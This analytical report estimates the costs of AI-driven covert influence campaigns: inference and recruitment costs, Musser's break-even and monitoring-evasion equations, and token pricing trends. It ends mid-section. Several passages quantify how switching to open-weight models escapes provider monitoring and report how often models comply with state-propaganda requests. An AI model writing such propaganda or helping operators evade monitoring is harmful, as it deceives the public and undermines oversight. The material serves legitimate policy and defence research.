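# What It Costs to Influence People One by One with Conversational AI

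## What "cost per person" means in an influence campaign

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a target public. Governments run such operations against other countries and their own citizens, and some hire outside firms to do it. Concealment distinguishes these efforts from ordinary political argument. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) counts any covert or deceptive attempt to sway an audience, whether its messages are true or false and whoever sends them. By early 2023, Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries. These operations usually used invented personas, imitation news sites and accounts that boosted one another's posts. Their operators wrote a message once and tried to get it to as many readers as possible.

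With conversational AI, a campaign can hold separate exchanges with thousands of people at once, often for a few cents each. Changing someone's mind costs more than that, because most people the campaign approaches never answer, and most of those who answer keep the opinion they had. Some who do change their minds change them back within weeks. The cost per person therefore depends a great deal on whether one counts everyone approached, those who answered, those who changed their minds, or those whose new opinion lasted.

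### The software and its price

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers train one by having it repeatedly predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, and by adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the predictions improve. The trained model can summarise a document, answer questions or argue a case. Goldstein and colleagues report that training a leading model from scratch cost at least tens of millions of dollars in 2022. An operator who uses somebody else's model does not pay for training but does pay for inference, which means running the trained model to produce replies.

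Companies that sell inference price it by the token, a unit of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token with roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Input and output tokens have different prices, and some models also generate hidden reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output. To write each reply in a conversation, the model has to process its instructions and everything both sides have said so far, so the tenth reply costs more than the first even if they are the same length.

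The costs are still small. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) estimates the cost of a test in which one model plays a user and talks with another. Running the model under test for 228 five-turn conversations cost between $0.60 and $28.70 in total, depending on the model, or about a quarter of a cent to 13 cents per conversation.

Most of the best-known models run on their developers' own servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer watching. The user pays to buy or rent computers but pays the developer no fee per token. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, though it can still publish a closed model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining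 feature of open-weight releases.

### Why persuasion in private needed a payroll

The cost per person of writing a broadcast message falls as more people read it. A post that takes an hour to write and reaches ten thousand people requires about a third of a second of labour per reader. In a conversation, a reply that fits one person's last remark is of little use to anyone else, so twice as many conversations take twice as much typing.

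Election campaigns have long paid for one-on-one conversations through door-to-door canvassing and phone banks. They have some reason to, since Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that research on persuasion often finds extended conversations particularly effective. Covert operators have tried them too. Workers at Russia's Internet Research Agency, the best-known "troll factory", posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists and sent direct messages to members of both groups. Iranian agents joined small Israeli WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels. Each conversation took up the time of a paid worker, even if troll-factory wages were modest, and that worker had to pass for a local. A misused idiom or a repeated grammatical mistake could give an account away. For these reasons, Goldstein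 and colleagues listed one-on-one chatbots among the new tactics that language models might make practical for propagandists.

Chatbots appeal to campaigns because they can ask what a person thinks, answer the objections that person raises, and drop arguments that aren't working. A television advertisement can do none of this, but a campaign can pay to show it to viewers who would rather be watching something else. A chatbot can only persuade people who choose to talk to it, which Chen and colleagues regard as the fundamental difficulty of persuasion by chatbot.

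### Four prices for one campaign

Four unit costs follow from this, and they can differ by a factor of thousands within a single campaign.

The *cost per message* is the cost of producing one reply. The *cost per conversation* includes inference for all the exchanges with one person and the time of any staff who read transcripts or step in. Neither figure includes the cost of finding someone to talk to.

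The *cost per engaged person* is a campaign's total cost divided by the number of people who answer the chatbot at least once. The total includes set-up costs, any advertisements or fake accounts the campaign bought, and opening messages to people who never replied. If each approach costs two cents and one person in a hundred replies, the campaign spends $2.00 per reply before the rest of the conversation.

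The *cost per lasting change* is the campaign's total spending divided by the number of additional people who hold the promoted view some weeks later because of the campaign. Counting clicks, shares or believers doesn't show how many people the campaign persuaded. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. Some of them might have come to believe it without Soviet influence, so measuring the campaign's lasting effect would require a comparison group that was never exposed to it.

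Cost per lasting change also measures only persuasion. Some operations aim to distract people from an unwelcome story, and those can succeed without changing anyone's opinion.

### Receiving and accepting

Political scientists separated reaching people from convincing them long before chatbots existed. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as a process of two steps: a person receives a message, and then accepts or rejects it. The American political scientist John Zaller built this into a fuller theory in a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. As a probability,

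P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt).

If only one in a hundred recipients takes in a message, and it convinces one in five of those who do, it changes two minds per thousand recipients.

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary of the theory, defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and comprehending it, so putting the words on someone's screen is not enough. The people most engaged with an issue are the most likely to receive messages about it. People also tend to resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. As a result, politically attentive people are easy to reach but well equipped to resist, while people who might give way more readily are often not listening. A campaign may therefore spend little to reach an audience but a lot to persuade it.

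Most research on persuasion by language models has measured only acceptance. Experimenters pay participants to sit through the message, which guarantees receipt, and Chen and colleagues argue that this design can badly overstate the threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that putting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. In the Yale team's own field test, inference made up about 1% of the cost of a conversation and recruitment made up the rest.

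The third part of Zaller's theory, as presented in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that people answer a survey question by averaging over the considerations that come most readily to mind. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a policy will have that case in mind, so an answer given on the spot will lean towards it. Weeks later, other considerations will have come back to mind, so the effect is likely to be largest when measured immediately.

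People who change their answer to a survey question may not change their vote. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) still thought the core model sound after twenty years, but he took seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys and then give those positions little weight when they vote. Lenz studied cues from politicians, not arguments from chatbots, so the result may not carry over. The finding is still reason enough to treat a lasting change of opinion separately from a vote, even though Chen and colleagues call their estimate, which is based on policy opinions, a cost per vote.

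### The formula

The pieces combine into one expression for the cost per lasting change, K:

**K = (F/N + A + R + M) / (E × S × G)**

The cost per lastingly changed person is the cost per engaged person divided by the fraction of engaged people whom the campaign lastingly changes. The values below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
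| F | Fixed costs, such as set-up and management | $50,000 |
| N | Number of engaged people | 100,000 |
| A | Cost of accounts, per engaged person | $0.20 |
| R | Recruitment cost: getting one person to start talking | $2.00 |
| M | Conversation cost, here for five messages | $0.05 |
| E | Immediate effect, as measured in a survey experiment | 10 percentage points |
| S | Share of that effect that lasts some weeks | 0.5 |
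| G | Field discount: share of a survey effect that survives in ordinary life | 0.5 |

Fixed costs come to $0.50 per engaged person, and accounts, recruitment and conversation bring the total to $2.75. The denominator is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one lasting change for every forty people engaged. Dividing $2.75 by 0.025 gives a cost of $110 per lasting change.

The campaign has spent $275,000 in total. If its conversations worked as well as those in a survey experiment, 10,000 additional people would hold the promoted view straight afterwards and 5,000 some weeks later. In ordinary life the effect would be half as large, leaving 2,500 people some weeks later. The campaign can truthfully report a cost of one cent per message, five cents per conversation, $2.75 per engaged person or $110 per lasting change of view.

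E must be the difference in the share of people who hold a view between those who had the conversation and a comparable group who did not. Many experiments instead report a shift in average agreement on a scale, which can rise by ten points if everyone becomes slightly more favorable to a proposal while still opposing it. Chen and colleagues recoded answers from a five-point scale as support or no support, which gives the kind of number the formula requires.

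The evidence behind the terms varies widely in quality. Estimates of F and N draw on economic models and takedown reports, which are public accounts by companies or governments of operations they have removed or exposed. Market prices inform A and the inference part of M, field tests inform R, survey experiments inform E, and follow-up surveys inform S. G rests on comparisons between survey and field results and on expert judgement.

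Changing one invented value at a time shows which of these gaps matter. If inference were free, K would fall only from $110 to $108. If recruitment cost half as much, K would fall to $70. If a paid worker handled each conversation, at an invented $2.00, K would be $188, so replacing that worker with a model cuts the conversation cost by more than 97% and the cost per lasting change by about 41%. A larger campaign spreads its fixed costs over more people, but with these numbers that could never bring K below $90. K might well rise instead, because a campaign that has already reached the people who were willing to talk must spend more to find others.

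The field discount changes the answer most. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain in the real world, the median answer was 14%, the lowest 1% and the highest 60%. In the invented example, K is $393 at the median, $5,500 at the lowest estimate and $92 at the highest. The experts were judging video advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The loss could be smaller for conversations, since an engaged person has at least typed an answer, while a viewer can look away from a video. It could also be larger, because a stranger who replies to a message while busy hasn't agreed to give the chatbot their attention, as participants in a paid study have.

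## Economic models of what automation saves a propagandist

Automation most directly affects the conversation cost, M. The earliest estimates of how much it saves are for a simpler job, writing social media posts, because journalists had reported what Russian troll factories paid for them. Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the cost of having people write every post with the cost of having them check a language model's drafts. Its figures for model prices and quality are out of date, but newer figures can be used in the same equations.

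### What a troll factory paid per post

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Covert employers don't publish either number, so Musser estimated both from press reports. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at 40,000 rubles a month, or $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars, depending on the exchange rate and the length of the working week. A 2014 report on the agency's budget implied average pay of $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to the agency, offered a reporter from the St Petersburg outlet *Fontanka* a job at the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

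Quotas differed even more than pay. Cyber Front Z required 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency's Twitter staff in 2014 had to produce five or six tweets an hour. Workers often met such quotas by pasting the same text repeatedly. Those posts counted towards the quota, so w/L already includes the saving from pasting.

Musser treated every hourly wage from $1.41 to $9.53 and every output from 5 to 25 posts an hour as equally likely, then drew 10,000 random combinations. The cost per post ranged from $0.06 to $1.91 and averaged $0.44.

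That average fits neither employer. Dividing each one's pay by its own quota gives roughly 6 to 14 cents per comment for Cyber Front Z and 58 cents to $1.09 per tweet for the agency in 2014. An operation that pays Cyber Front Z rates can therefore save much less by automating than Musser's averages imply.

### Checking drafts instead of writing posts

In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token for GPT-4, so a 40-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed up to 2.4 cents per post for operators who ran a model on their own machines. If nobody checks the output, a model that costs FC dollars to set up pays for itself after FC/(w/L − IC) posts, where w/L is the labor cost of a human-written post and IC is the inference cost of a generated one. With Musser's averages, an operator recovers $10,000 of set-up costs after about 23,000 posts.

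Musser thought few operators would let a 2023 model post unsupervised, except perhaps in campaigns meant only to distract. The main model therefore has a worker prompt for drafts, read them and approve the good ones. It needs two more quantities:

- α is how many times faster a worker can obtain and review a draft than write a post from scratch.
- p is the share of drafts that the operator can use, possibly after a light edit.

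Reviewing one draft costs w/(αL) in wages plus IC in inference. The worker needs 1/p drafts, on average, to find a usable one. A team of worker and model is therefore cheaper than a human writer when

**(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L**

Dividing both sides by w/L and rearranging gives p > 1/α + IC × L/w. When inference costs little compared with wages, the last term is close to zero, so the condition is approximately α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, the worker must review more than four drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

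Goldstein and colleagues, including Musser, had already published a rougher version of this calculation. They compared how many posts a person can review in an hour with how many that person can write. They left out the cost of inference because, they argued, it can fall to little more than the cost of electricity. They calculated that if more than 20% of a model's outputs are usable, the model saves money as long as a person can read five posts in the time it takes to write one, which they considered a very moderate assumption.

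The weakest input is α, since nobody had timed propagandists at this work, so Musser estimated it from studies of programmers. At Google, programmers accepted a quarter of a model's code suggestions and worked about 6% faster overall, which implies an α of 4.26. Other coding data suggested values up to about 10, so Musser sampled from 2 to 10. A reviewer who spends longer fixing drafts can use more of them but gets through fewer, so raising the share of usable drafts lowers α.

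On average, the model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. In the rearranged inequality, averaged over Musser's ranges, review time accounts for about 20 of those 25 percentage points and inference for most of the rest.

If 75% of drafts are usable, the cost of a post falls from 44 cents to about 13. Over ten million posts, that saves more than $3 million, although the 95% range runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures up to December 2021 that accounts tied to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and Russian accounts 5 million. Some of the disclosed accounts were already automated (many of the Saudi and Egyptian ones posted verses from the Quran), so they had no writers' wages to save.

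### What monitoring by the provider costs the propagandist

Musser wrote λ for the probability that any one draft leads a closed model's provider to ban the account, and P for the cost of getting going again, which the paper put at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. The expected cost of a usable post becomes

**(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p**

Rejected drafts add to the risk of a ban because the provider sees them too. For a model with 75% usable drafts, a ban for every thousand drafts adds about $90,000 to the cost of ten million posts, which is small next to a saving of $3 million. A ban for every hundred adds about $900,000. A ban for every ten would add $9 million, so the propagandist would go back to human writers long before bans became that frequent, and better detection would then add no further cost.

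In Musser's simulations, monitoring costs the propagandist very little if the detection rate is below about 0.1% per draft, and at 10% the incentive to use the model is gone. For the 75% model, the tipping point is around 4%, with a 95% range of 0.9% to 12%. In a companion article for CSET, Musser conceded that a provider would find a 10% detection rate extremely hard to achieve.

These results assume that human writers are the only alternative. If the propagandist can download an open-weight model instead, monitoring can never cost more than the difference between using the closed model and using the open one. For n posts, where the closed model's usable share is p₁ and the open model's is p₂, that ceiling is

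**n × (w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)**

With both models above 50% and the open one 90% as good as the closed one, Musser put the ceiling at under $250,000 for ten million posts. A detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to reach it. Beyond that point, stricter monitoring just moves the propagandist to a model that nobody monitors. (Elsewhere the paper gives a ceiling of $740,000 for a closed model at 75% and an open one at 70%. Its own formula gives about $96,000 for that case.)

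Musser also compared the fixed costs. If $600 of further training makes an open model as reliable as a closed one, with 85% of drafts usable, and the closed model's provider detects 0.1% of drafts, the open model is cheaper for any campaign of more than about 130,000 posts. Training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million, in the hope of perfect reliability, would pay off only after about 410 million posts. The Chinese government may post that many comments in a year, according to an academic estimate Musser cites, but it spreads the work across many offices, none of which would recover the investment alone.

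### The same sums with 2026 models

Generating text has become cheaper, but its cost is the least important term in the model. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven current models for misleading news articles, which cost 0.13 to 4.34 cents each to generate. Several of these models can now produce a whole article for a cent, roughly what Musser allowed for a 40-token post.

Reliability is harder to estimate because it depends on both a model's ability and how often it refuses. Open-weight models are still somewhat less able than closed ones. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A separate comparison, *How far behind are open models*, put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

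Open-weight models are often less likely than closed ones to refuse a propagandist's requests. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. Closed models repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful in 9% to 66% of responses, and open-weight models did so in 25% to 91%. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* reports a similar spread, from 5.75% to 80%, in adversarial tests of eight models.

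The table reworks Musser's ten-million-post campaign using those compliance rates as p. It keeps the 2023 wages and review speeds, at which review costs about 9 cents a draft, and adds one cent for inference.

| Who writes the drafts | Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers only | n/a | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 13.2% | $0.76 | $7.6 million |
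| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 44.5% | $0.22 | $2.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 66.5% | $0.15 | $1.5 million |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 78.3% | $0.13 | $1.3 million |

A compliant draft may still be badly written, so the true usable shares could be lower. But a reviewer can discard a refusal at a glance, so the table overstates the cost of using models that refuse often.

Musser's estimate of the saving still holds, with Gemma 4 saving $3.1 million. The break-even point also holds, at about 23% with these inputs, because it depends mostly on how fast people read. Some models on the market now fall above it and others below. The three Anthropic models that Quelle and colleagues tested complied 9% to 13% of the time, so a propagandist limited to them would do better to pay writers.

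The assumption that the closed model is the propagandist's first choice no longer holds. For claims like these, both open models in the table beat GPT-5.6 Sol even if its provider bans no one, so monitoring imposes no cost.

Closed models keep an advantage, if any, only for material they don't refuse to write, and state-linked outlets publish plenty of harmless content. On uncontroversial political facts, Quelle and colleagues found compliance of 95% to 97% for OpenAI's current models and 97% for Gemma 4. If a closed model's drafts were usable 95% of the time, and the lag in ability still made an open model's drafts usable only 90% as often, monitoring could add at most about $117,000 to the cost of ten million posts. The later discussion of defences covers what providers should do about this.

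Running an open model doesn't take much equipment either. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing needs of past disinformation campaigns, including automated posting around the Brexit referendum, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would have met even the high estimates. Puri acknowledged that nobody has fully shown such small models to be good enough for this work. In tests by Quelle and colleagues, three Ministral models of 3 to 14 billion parameters complied about 90% of the time, but in more than 60% of their responses they made the claim more harmful, for example by inventing details. A propagandist who wants a consistent story might have to discard many of those responses.

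### Taking the reviewer out

A reviewed draft costs ten cents, about nine of which are wages. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) derives a general rule: when AI gets slightly cheaper, the percentage fall in the cost of content equals AI's share of that cost multiplied by the percentage fall in AI's price. Low-quality content relies more on AI, so it gets cheaper faster. Halving the price of inference cuts the cost of a reviewed draft from 10 cents to 9.5 but halves the cost of an unreviewed one, so the continuing fall in inference prices matters mainly to operators who don't review drafts.

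Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message by April 2023, which suggests that some operators had stopped reading the drafts before posting them.

The reviewer is a bigger obstacle for conversations than for posts. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a reviewer checks 90 drafts an hour, or one every 40 seconds. With Gemma 4's compliance rate, five approved replies would cost about 64 cents, and the recipient would have to wait for each one. Without a reviewer, the same five replies would cost a few cents at most. A campaign that wants cheap conversations therefore has to send replies unreviewed and accept the risk that some will embarrass it.

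*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) gives a cost for such conversations. Participants debated GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, in three rounds: an introduction, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In the most elaborate version, three copies of the model worked together on each reply and used about 20,000 input tokens and 2,400 output tokens per debate. A debate lasted about 15 minutes and cost $0.0045. The researchers compared that cost with the cost of three kinds of human labour.

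| Human labour | Reported pay | Labour cost of one debate | Multiple of the model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam workers held in Myanmar | $2.13 an hour | $0.53 | 119 |
| Clerical workers in India | $0.50 to $0.80 an hour | $0.13 to $0.20 | 28 to 45 |
| Russian troll-farm workers | $660 a month for 100 comments a day | $0.66 | 147 |

In the troll-farm row, a debate counts as three comments at 22 cents each, a price within Musser's range. Timm and colleagues doubt that the Myanmar wage is representative, since the workers are trafficking victims whose pay is subject to deductions. Their comparison assumes that a worker handles one debate at a time. If a scammer can handle four chats at once, the multiple of 119 drops to about 30.

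These multiples differ greatly from Musser's result, in which a reviewed post costs about a third as much as a hand-written one. Most of the difference comes from the cost of the reviewer's time. If Musser's model left out review and counted only one cent for inference, the cost of a 44-cent post would fall to one cent, a 44-fold reduction.

Timm and colleagues write that $100 would pay for debates with about 300,000 people, but this is an arithmetic error. At the paper's own figure of $0.0045 per debate, $100 pays for about 22,000 debates, and 300,000 would cost roughly $1,350, which is still trivial for a government.

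The cost per debate can be calculated by counting tokens, but it is much less certain whether the debates work. The study had only 33 participants, who took part in a total of 198 debates and reading sessions. The elaborate version moved 51% of participants at least one point towards the model's side on a seven-point scale, compared with 32% for a short argument written by a person. Each figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the true difference could be close to zero.

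The clearest field evidence on automation concerns articles. *Generative propaganda* (2025) examined a Russia-linked propaganda site that adopted generative AI. The site then published more articles on a broader range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site's operators seem to have used automation to publish more, but the results don't show whether they also spent less.

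Not every operator tries to minimise costs. Musser points out that a government department whose standing depends on its headcount may not want to replace its writers. Ease of use may also matter more than price. Deepfake video, for example, remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed.

### Costs outside the models

Musser's economic model covers only the cost of producing content. It assumes an existing propaganda outlet that has already paid for its accounts, though Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts can cost more than writing its content. The model ignores reach, so a post costs the same whether no one sees it or a million people read it. It also leaves out the value of better writing, although a language model that avoids a foreign writer's telltale mistakes might be worth having even if it saved no money.

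Timm and colleagues left out recruitment because they found their participants through Prolific, a service that supplies people for paid studies. Both papers help estimate only M and a little of F in the formula for cost per lasting change. The part of M they price most directly is inference, which made up about $0.05 of the $3.68 per conversation in the field test by Chen and colleagues.

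## Market prices for model use and for fake accounts

For each new reply, a chatbot's software normally sends the model its instructions and the whole conversation again, so the customer pays for most of the text in a long conversation many times. OpenAI can store the conversation so that customers send only the newest message, but according to its documentation they still pay for all the earlier text as input each time.

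### The price of ten exchanges

Suppose a chatbot's instructions are P tokens long, the person writes u tokens per message and the bot writes b tokens per reply. Over n exchanges the customer pays for nb output tokens and for this many input tokens:

**nP + nu + (u + b) × n(n − 1)/2**

The first term covers the instructions, which the software sends n times, and the second covers the person's n new messages. The third covers earlier exchanges, since the software resends the first exchange n − 1 times, the second n − 2 times, and so on. This third term grows roughly with the square of n, so doubling the length of a long conversation far more than doubles its cost.

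Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges, with instructions of 1,500 tokens (about 1,100 words), messages of 60 tokens and replies of 350 tokens. It would use 34,050 input tokens, of which 15,000 are instructions, 600 are new messages and 18,450 are earlier messages and replies sent again. The bot would write 3,500 tokens. Twenty exchanges would need 109,100 input tokens, more than three times as many as ten.

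The table shows the cost of the ten-exchange conversation on a cheap, a mid-range and a frontier model, using OpenAI's list prices from late 2026. The last column applies a discount for repeated text.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Ten exchanges | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.5 cents | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 10.3 cents | 5.1 cents |
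| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 41.2 cents | 20.4 cents |

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same prices for a frontier model as OpenAI, $8 and $40. Hidden reasoning can add a lot to the cost. If each model generated 1,000 reasoning tokens before every reply, the conversation would cost about 1 cent on Luna and 81 cents on Astra.

Astra, the frontier model, costs 80 times as much as Luna, but the cost per lasting change differs much less. The invented campaign used earlier to illustrate that formula assumed five cents per conversation, which gave $110 per lasting change. Replacing the five cents with each model's price for ten exchanges gives $108 with Luna and $124 with Astra. An operator would therefore do better to pay for Astra if it changed at least 15% more minds than Luna, for example by raising the immediate effect from 10 percentage points to 11.5.

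### Caching and summarised memory

Caching lets the provider save a model's calculations on the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save text, then 5% of the normal price each time Sol or Astra reuses it, or 10% for Luna. The saved text must be at least 1,024 tokens long. In the worked conversation, the customer pays to save 5,250 tokens and to reuse 28,800. On Astra, this cuts the input cost from 27 cents to about 6. Output still costs 14 cents, so the total falls from 41 cents to about 20.

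The saving from caching depends on how fast people answer. Saved text stays available for at least 30 minutes, or for at least 12 hours if the customer pays 2.5 times the normal price to save it. Participants in a paid study complete their ten exchanges in one sitting, but a stranger on a messaging app may take a day to answer. If the saved text expired before every reply, the conversation would cost 48 cents on Astra, compared with 41 cents with caching switched off.

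An operator can also replace the older part of a conversation with a short summary. If the summary is m tokens long, the total input is n × (P + m + u), which grows in proportion to the number of exchanges. With a 300-token summary, ten exchanges take 18,600 input tokens, 45% fewer than with the full history. If a conversation goes on for weeks and reaches a hundred exchanges, it would take 2.19 million input tokens with the full history and 186,000 with the summary. On Astra, the summary cuts the cost from $18.88 to $2.89, not counting the cost of writing the summaries.

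Summaries can leave out something the person said, and the bot may then contradict itself or ask the same question twice. They also make caching less effective, because the provider can no longer reuse what it saved once the earlier part of the conversation is rewritten.

### How fast prices are falling

The debates that Timm and colleagues ran on GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in mid-2024, cost $0.0045 each. The same number of tokens costs $0.0032 on GPT-6 Luna, 29% less after more than two years. But models in Luna's price range have become far more capable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, did as well for $0.0004 a question.

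The price of cheap models has fallen modestly, while the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen steeply. Published rates of decline vary widely, largely because researchers hold different things fixed.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Score on a benchmark | Mostly the past three years | 13-fold (92%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold (80–90%) |
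| Zhang and colleagues, quality-adjusted index | Capability, speed and other features | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4-fold (71%) |
| Du, cheap models | Tier of the market | 2020 to March 2026 | 1.9-fold (47%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | Nothing | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.2-fold (17%) |

Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slowest in games, at 7- to 10-fold. The price of a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reached it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. They consider their numbers reasonably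 representative but not exact, since benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

This is a much narrower range than Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which was a 9- to 900-fold fall a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difference in *The Price of Progress*. The earlier work tracked the price per token, which overstates the saving if newer models use more tokens to answer the same question. It also included 2023, when the market was new and prices may have fallen unusually fast, and compared far fewer models. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and found a 5- to 10-fold fall for the models that offered the best value at the time. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

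Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. They looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a markup because any company can offer them, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. They attribute the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) bases its quality-adjusted index on weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from nearly every company. The index estimates what a token would cost if capability, speed and a few other features had not changed. It is bound to fall more slowly than Roodman and Bye's measure because it gives more weight to the models people use most, while theirs follows whichever model is cheapest at a given score. The average price buyers paid fell even more slowly,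 by 17% a year, because buyers spent much of the saving on better models.

Nearly all of the fall in prices came from new models. Sellers changed a model's list price in only 3.5% of the weeks that Zhang and colleagues observed, and when they changed the price of a widely used model, they raised it as often as they lowered it. A campaign that sticks with one model therefore saves almost nothing as the market gets cheaper. Anthropic's latest reduction also came with a new model, Fable 5.2, which it priced at $8 and $40, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

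In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into cheap, mid-range and flagship tiers and tracked the price per token in each. Prices took about 1.1 years to halve in the cheap tier and 1.55 years in the mid-range tier, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. The fit is loose even in the two tiers where prices fell, and Du defined the tiers partly by price, which limits how far the price within a tier can fall. The study is still a useful check on larger estimates of the decline, because an operator who always buys from the same tier sees something closer to Du's rates than to a 13-fold annual fall.

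### Why the best models became dearer to run

Over the same period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price per token mostly fell, but developers built bigger models and had them generate far more text before answering. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on a set of visual puzzles.

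Developers accept these costs because the extra reasoning improves results. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker explained that reasoning models get more accurate on many tasks the longer they think. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved only about half as fast if spending on each run of the test had stayed the same.

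Matching last year's best score now costs less, but reaching this year's best score costs more than reaching last year's did at the time. A campaign pays that higher cost only if it uses the best available model and lets it think at length.

### Whether persuasion follows the same curve

None of these benchmarks measures persuasion. A campaign needs replies good enough to shift opinions, not PhD-level chemistry, so the relevant rate of price decline depends on when models became able to write such replies. If they reached that level years ago, the steep early fall in its price is over and the slower later rates apply. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the lowest-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.7-fold a year, compared with 31-fold for the highest-scoring group.

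Persuasion may not need a frontier model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports on experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The researchers concluded that model size was not the main driver of persuasiveness, and that further training could make very small models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones.

The OpenRouter sales data also support this, though less directly. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of programming work in nine weeks, as buyers move to newer models. It takes seven months to lose half its share of role-play, which is probably the marketplace category closest to a chatbot that argues in character. In translation, frontier models don't lose share at all. People who buy conversation may gain less from the newest model than people who buy code. Users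 may also stay out of habit, or because they like how a particular model writes.

If a cheap model is good enough, further price cuts would save very little. A 13-fold fall in the price of Luna would save less than half a cent per conversation, and about 19 cents per lasting change in the invented campaign. Falling prices would matter more if a frontier model turned out to be much more persuasive, because they would make it affordable for operators who are now unwilling to pay 41 cents.

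### Running a model on one's own computer

An operator who uses an open-weight model can avoid both the list price and the provider's monitoring. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, tested whether models of up to about 30 billion parameters could keep up a political persona. A later summary, *AI Propaganda Factories* (Olejnik, 2025), describes the computer he used as a powerful laptop. Three of the four models were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

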